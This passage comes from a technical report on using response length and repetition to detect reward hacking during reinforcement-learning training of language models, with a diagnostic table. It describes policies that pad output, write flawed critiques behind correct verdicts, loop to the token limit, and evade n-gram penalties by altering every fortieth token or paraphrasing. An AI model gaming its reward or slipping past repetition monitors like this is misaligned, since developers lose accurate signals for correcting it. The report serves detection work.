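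Whether this is reward hacking depends on why the developer wanted the reasoning. The nine-token answers received about the same reward as the earlier long ones, so the reasoning had apparently done little to make the verdict more accurate. The shorter response is an improvement if only the verdict matters, but it omits reasoning that a moderator could use to explain or check a decision, and the reward never measured how useful the reasoning was for that.

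### Exploits that change neither number

Wang and colleagues also found that models sometimes made the right choice but wrote a critique that was wrong or missed the main fault. Among Gemini 2.5 Pro's correct choices, 26% came with a flawed critique, and the rate was 34% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 44% for a 7-billion-parameter judge. With only two options, a model can often guess correctly. A reward for the choice alone then reinforces the bad critique, which can be as short and as free of repetition as a good one. In mathematics, where a correct final answer is much harder to guess, such mismatches were very rare.

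The timing of a search agent's collapse is a more serious warning. *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training: What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026) catalogues failures from one practitioner's training runs on one or a few GPUs. The agent earned points for a correct answer and for good search behaviour, such as basing its answer on the passages it had found. These points were added together, so the agent could earn the behaviour points even when its answer was wrong.

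By step 500, the agent answered about 26.8% of held-out questions correctly. By step 1,000, its training reward had risen to about 0.50, but held-out accuracy had dropped to 19.9%. Responses became drastically longer and started hitting the token limit only at around step 1,302, at least 300 steps after held-out accuracy had revealed a problem. Verma responded by doubling the limit, but this was the wrong remedy, and the collapse returned by step 1,416. Verma then proposes multiplying the behavioural points by a factor that is zero when the answer is completely wrong.

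A count of repeated words can also miss repeated ideas. In *Know When to Stop*, Lee, Dai and colleagues (2026) analysed 960 responses by a 4-billion-parameter reasoning model to problems from AIME 2024. They sorted the responses into five groups by length and counted how often each response returned to the same numbers in its calculations. In the shortest group, wrong responses did this 14.6 times per 100 words and correct ones 4.9 times. The gap persisted in every group but the longest. Problem difficulty may explain part of the gap, since the wrong responses in a group probably come from harder problems, but the result shows that responses of similar length can differ greatly in how much progress they make.

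Changing a few words can also defeat an n-gram measure. Lee and colleagues compare 200-token windows by their five-token sequences. They divide the number of sequences that two windows share by the number of distinct sequences across the two windows, and flag the response if the result exceeds 0.4. If a model copies a passage but changes every tenth token, half of the five-token sequences stay the same, the score is about 0.33, and the response is not flagged. The penalty used by Yeo and colleagues would also miss the copy, since no run of 40 tokens is identical. Rep-4 would still count about 60% of the copy's four-grams as duplicates.

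Their length measure has a different weakness: it can miss loops when many responses to the same prompt have them. It flags a response that is more than two standard deviations longer than the average for its prompt, which is a sensible way to allow for hard prompts. But if a fraction p of the responses loop to the same great length and the others are all equally short, each looping response is √((1 − p)/p) standard deviations longer than average, which exceeds two only when p is below 20%. With 16 responses per prompt, as in their training runs, the measure would flag all the looping responses if there were three, but none if there were four. With only four responses per prompt, it can never flag anything.

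Averages can hide loops that occur in only a few responses, and a response can start repeating its ideas before it repeats any words. A policy can also get worse while its length curve looks exactly right, as in the Llama experiment, where a length penalty left the policy overconfident and less accurate.

### When training penalises the measure

Once a repetition measure becomes part of the reward, a low score is harder to interpret. The policy may have stopped padding, or it may have learned to pad in ways the measure doesn't detect. The better benchmark scores in the experiment by Yeo and colleagues suggest that their policy mostly stopped. A stronger or longer-trained policy might not, since changing one token in every 40 avoids their penalty completely. *LongWriter-Zero* has already described a model that repeated itself in paraphrase.

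One precaution is to monitor repetition with a measure other than the one in the reward. If a policy copies a long passage and changes every fortieth token, the 40-gram penalty doesn't apply, but rep-4 still counts 90% of the copy's four-grams as duplicates. A measure of similarity in meaning would catch looser paraphrases, but would also flag legitimate restatements more often.

No study seems to have directly tested whether a repetition measure stays informative after a model is trained against it. *Proactive Monitoring and Mitigation of Reward Hacking in Recursively Improving AI* (2026) provides the nearest evidence. Its monitors of a model's internal activations still caught nearly all hacking responses after training penalised hacking through the reward, but flagged nothing after training penalised it directly in the loss. The 40-gram penalty works through the reward, which is mildly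 encouraging. However, a model can evade a text count just by changing its wording, so the result may not carry over.

### False alarms

Code, tables and proofs by cases are legitimately repetitive, so a policy's repetition ratio may rise because it is writing more of them. Mean response length can also change when the difficulty of the prompts changes. Suppose a policy writes 1,000 tokens on easy problems and 5,000 on hard ones. If the share of hard problems rises from 20% to 50%, mean length goes from 1,800 to 3,000 tokens, even though the policy has not changed. Measuring length on a fixed set of prompts throughout training avoids this problem.

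Length can also rise because the policy is moving back toward the starting model's style. When Yeo and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B without first fine-tuning it on long solutions, its responses shortened and then lengthened again, but never exceeded their original length. The KL divergence from the starting model fell as length rose, so the policy was probably drifting back toward that model's style. Accuracy improved steadily. It would have been wrong to interpret the rise in length as reward hacking or as the model learning to reason at greater length.

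Changing the token limit affects response length, truncation and accuracy at once. Yeo and colleagues trained the same Llama model with total limits of about 4,000, 8,000 and 16,000 tokens, using the same number of training samples for each. The model with the 8,000-token limit performed best. They suggest that a model needs more training to use a larger limit well. If responses become longer and less accurate after a developer raises the limit, the cause could therefore be insufficient training, reward hacking or both.

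Sampling settings can cause a bigger false alarm. Verma found software that silently set the temperature to zero whenever it drew only one sample per prompt. Models loop far more often at temperature zero, so switching from several samples to one could sharply increase looping even if the model's weights stayed the same.

Other software faults can look even more like reward hacking. In one case from Verma's catalogue, the program that generates responses produces gibberish after its first attempt to load updated weights. In another, training and evaluation use different prompt formats, so the training reward rises while held-out scores fall. Frequent formatting errors in evaluation but not in training are a sign of the second fault.

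### How early the signs appear

Verma reports that most failed runs give some warning 30 to 100 steps before the reward curve visibly breaks, and recommends watching for falling randomness in the policy's token choices, shrinking variation in reward, a sudden rise in KL divergence, large gradients and more formatting errors. Length and repetition are not on this list, but they appear elsewhere in the catalogue as symptoms of particular failures. Repetition hacking typically develops over steps 50 to 150, and unhelpful growth in length typically develops over steps 100 to 200.

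These ranges come from one person's experience with small training budgets, and they don't transfer well to other runs. Sinha and colleagues saw padding early in training, Wang and colleagues saw repeated critiques late, and Verma's own search agent failed after about a thousand steps. Steps also differ between runs in how many responses they use and how large an update they make.

*SimHack* (2026) studied the timing of hacking on a larger scale, with 325 reinforcement-learning runs on coding problems. How often the model hacked before training was not enough to predict when detectable hacking would begin, because the training recipe and chance also mattered. Sampling more responses per prompt made hacking start earlier, and ordering the problems from easy to hard made hacking worse. That ordering also makes responses longer for reasons unrelated to hacking, so an increase in length is harder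 to interpret when it is used.

A developer can check for warning signs before training by sampling responses from the initial model and sorting them by the reward they would receive. *Gains and Collapse in On-Policy Distillation* (2026) did this for a method in which a teacher model scores a student's own responses. In one setting, the highest-scoring responses were more often correct, and none showed severe repetition. In another, almost none of the highest-scoring responses were correct, and they were longer, more repetitive and more likely to hit the token limit. Such responses were rare at first, so an average over all the initial responses would have shown little sign of them, but training made them more common.

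There appears to be no published error rate for length or repetition as a detector of reward hacking. Most of the evidence comes from failures that researchers noticed and then explained. These cases show that the signs can accompany reward hacking, but not how often they also appear in healthy runs, which greatly affects how often an alarm is right. For example, if 20% of runs involve reward hacking, and an alarm goes off in 80% of those and in 30% of healthy runs, then 100 runs would produce 16 correct alarms and 24 false ones, so only 40% of alarms would be correct.

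Frequent checks make a false alarm more likely during a run. If each check has a 1% chance of a false alarm and the checks are independent, 100 checks have a 63% chance of at least one. Successive checkpoints resemble each other, so the true figure is probably lower, but a threshold that seems strict for one checkpoint can be too loose for a whole run. Requiring the signal to persist reduces false alarms. Verma, for example, acts on low randomness only after about ten consecutive steps below the threshold.

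### Reading the numbers together

The table combines Verma's catalogue with the other cases. It applies when the developer uses the same prompts and sampling settings throughout and measures repetition in fixed-size windows, so that longer responses don't automatically score higher. The causes listed are starting points for investigation, because a run can have more than one.

| Length | Repetition | Truncation share | Proxy reward | Held-out quality | Likely cause | First check |
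|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up | Flat | Flat | Up | Up | Useful extra work | Compare old and new responses of equal length |
| Up | Flat | Flat | Up | Flat | Padding, or length bias in the algorithm | Measure length separately for correct and wrong answers |
| Up | Up | Flat | Up | Flat or down | Repetition that earns reward | Remove the repeats and score the responses again |
| Up | Up | Up | Flat or down | Down | Loops that run to the limit | Measure the starting model's loop rate under the same settings |
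| Up | Flat | Up | Flat | Flat | A limit too low for the problems | Run the same checkpoint with a higher limit |
| Down | Flat | Down | Up | Up | Fewer long, failed attempts | Measure length separately for correct and wrong answers |
| Down | Flat | Flat or down | Flat or up | Flat or down | Missing reasoning or explanation | Grade the explanations separately |
| Flat | Flat | Flat | Up | Down | An exploit unrelated to length | Plot each part of the reward and read the highest-scoring responses |
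| Sudden jump | Sudden jump | Up | Down | Down | Changed sampling or faulty software | Generate new responses from an older checkpoint |

Removing repeated text from the responses and scoring them again tests whether the reward favors repetition, and it takes little compute. If the score drops, the repeated text was raising it, whether through a learned judge or an explicit length reward. If the score stays the same or rises, the cause of the repetition more likely lies in the training algorithm or the starting model. The edited text must still make sense, because a learned reward model may also give a lower score to text with an abrupt gap.

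The first two rows differ only in held-out quality, so length, repetition, truncation and proxy reward aren't enough to tell useful work from padding. The held-out test also has to be large enough to detect a difference in quality. Verma ranked several models on 36 examples and found that the order changed when the test grew to 500. For a model that gets about half the questions right, the standard error of measured accuracy is roughly eight percentage points with 36 examples and two with 500. A 36-example test could easily have missed the search agent's seven-point fall in accuracy.
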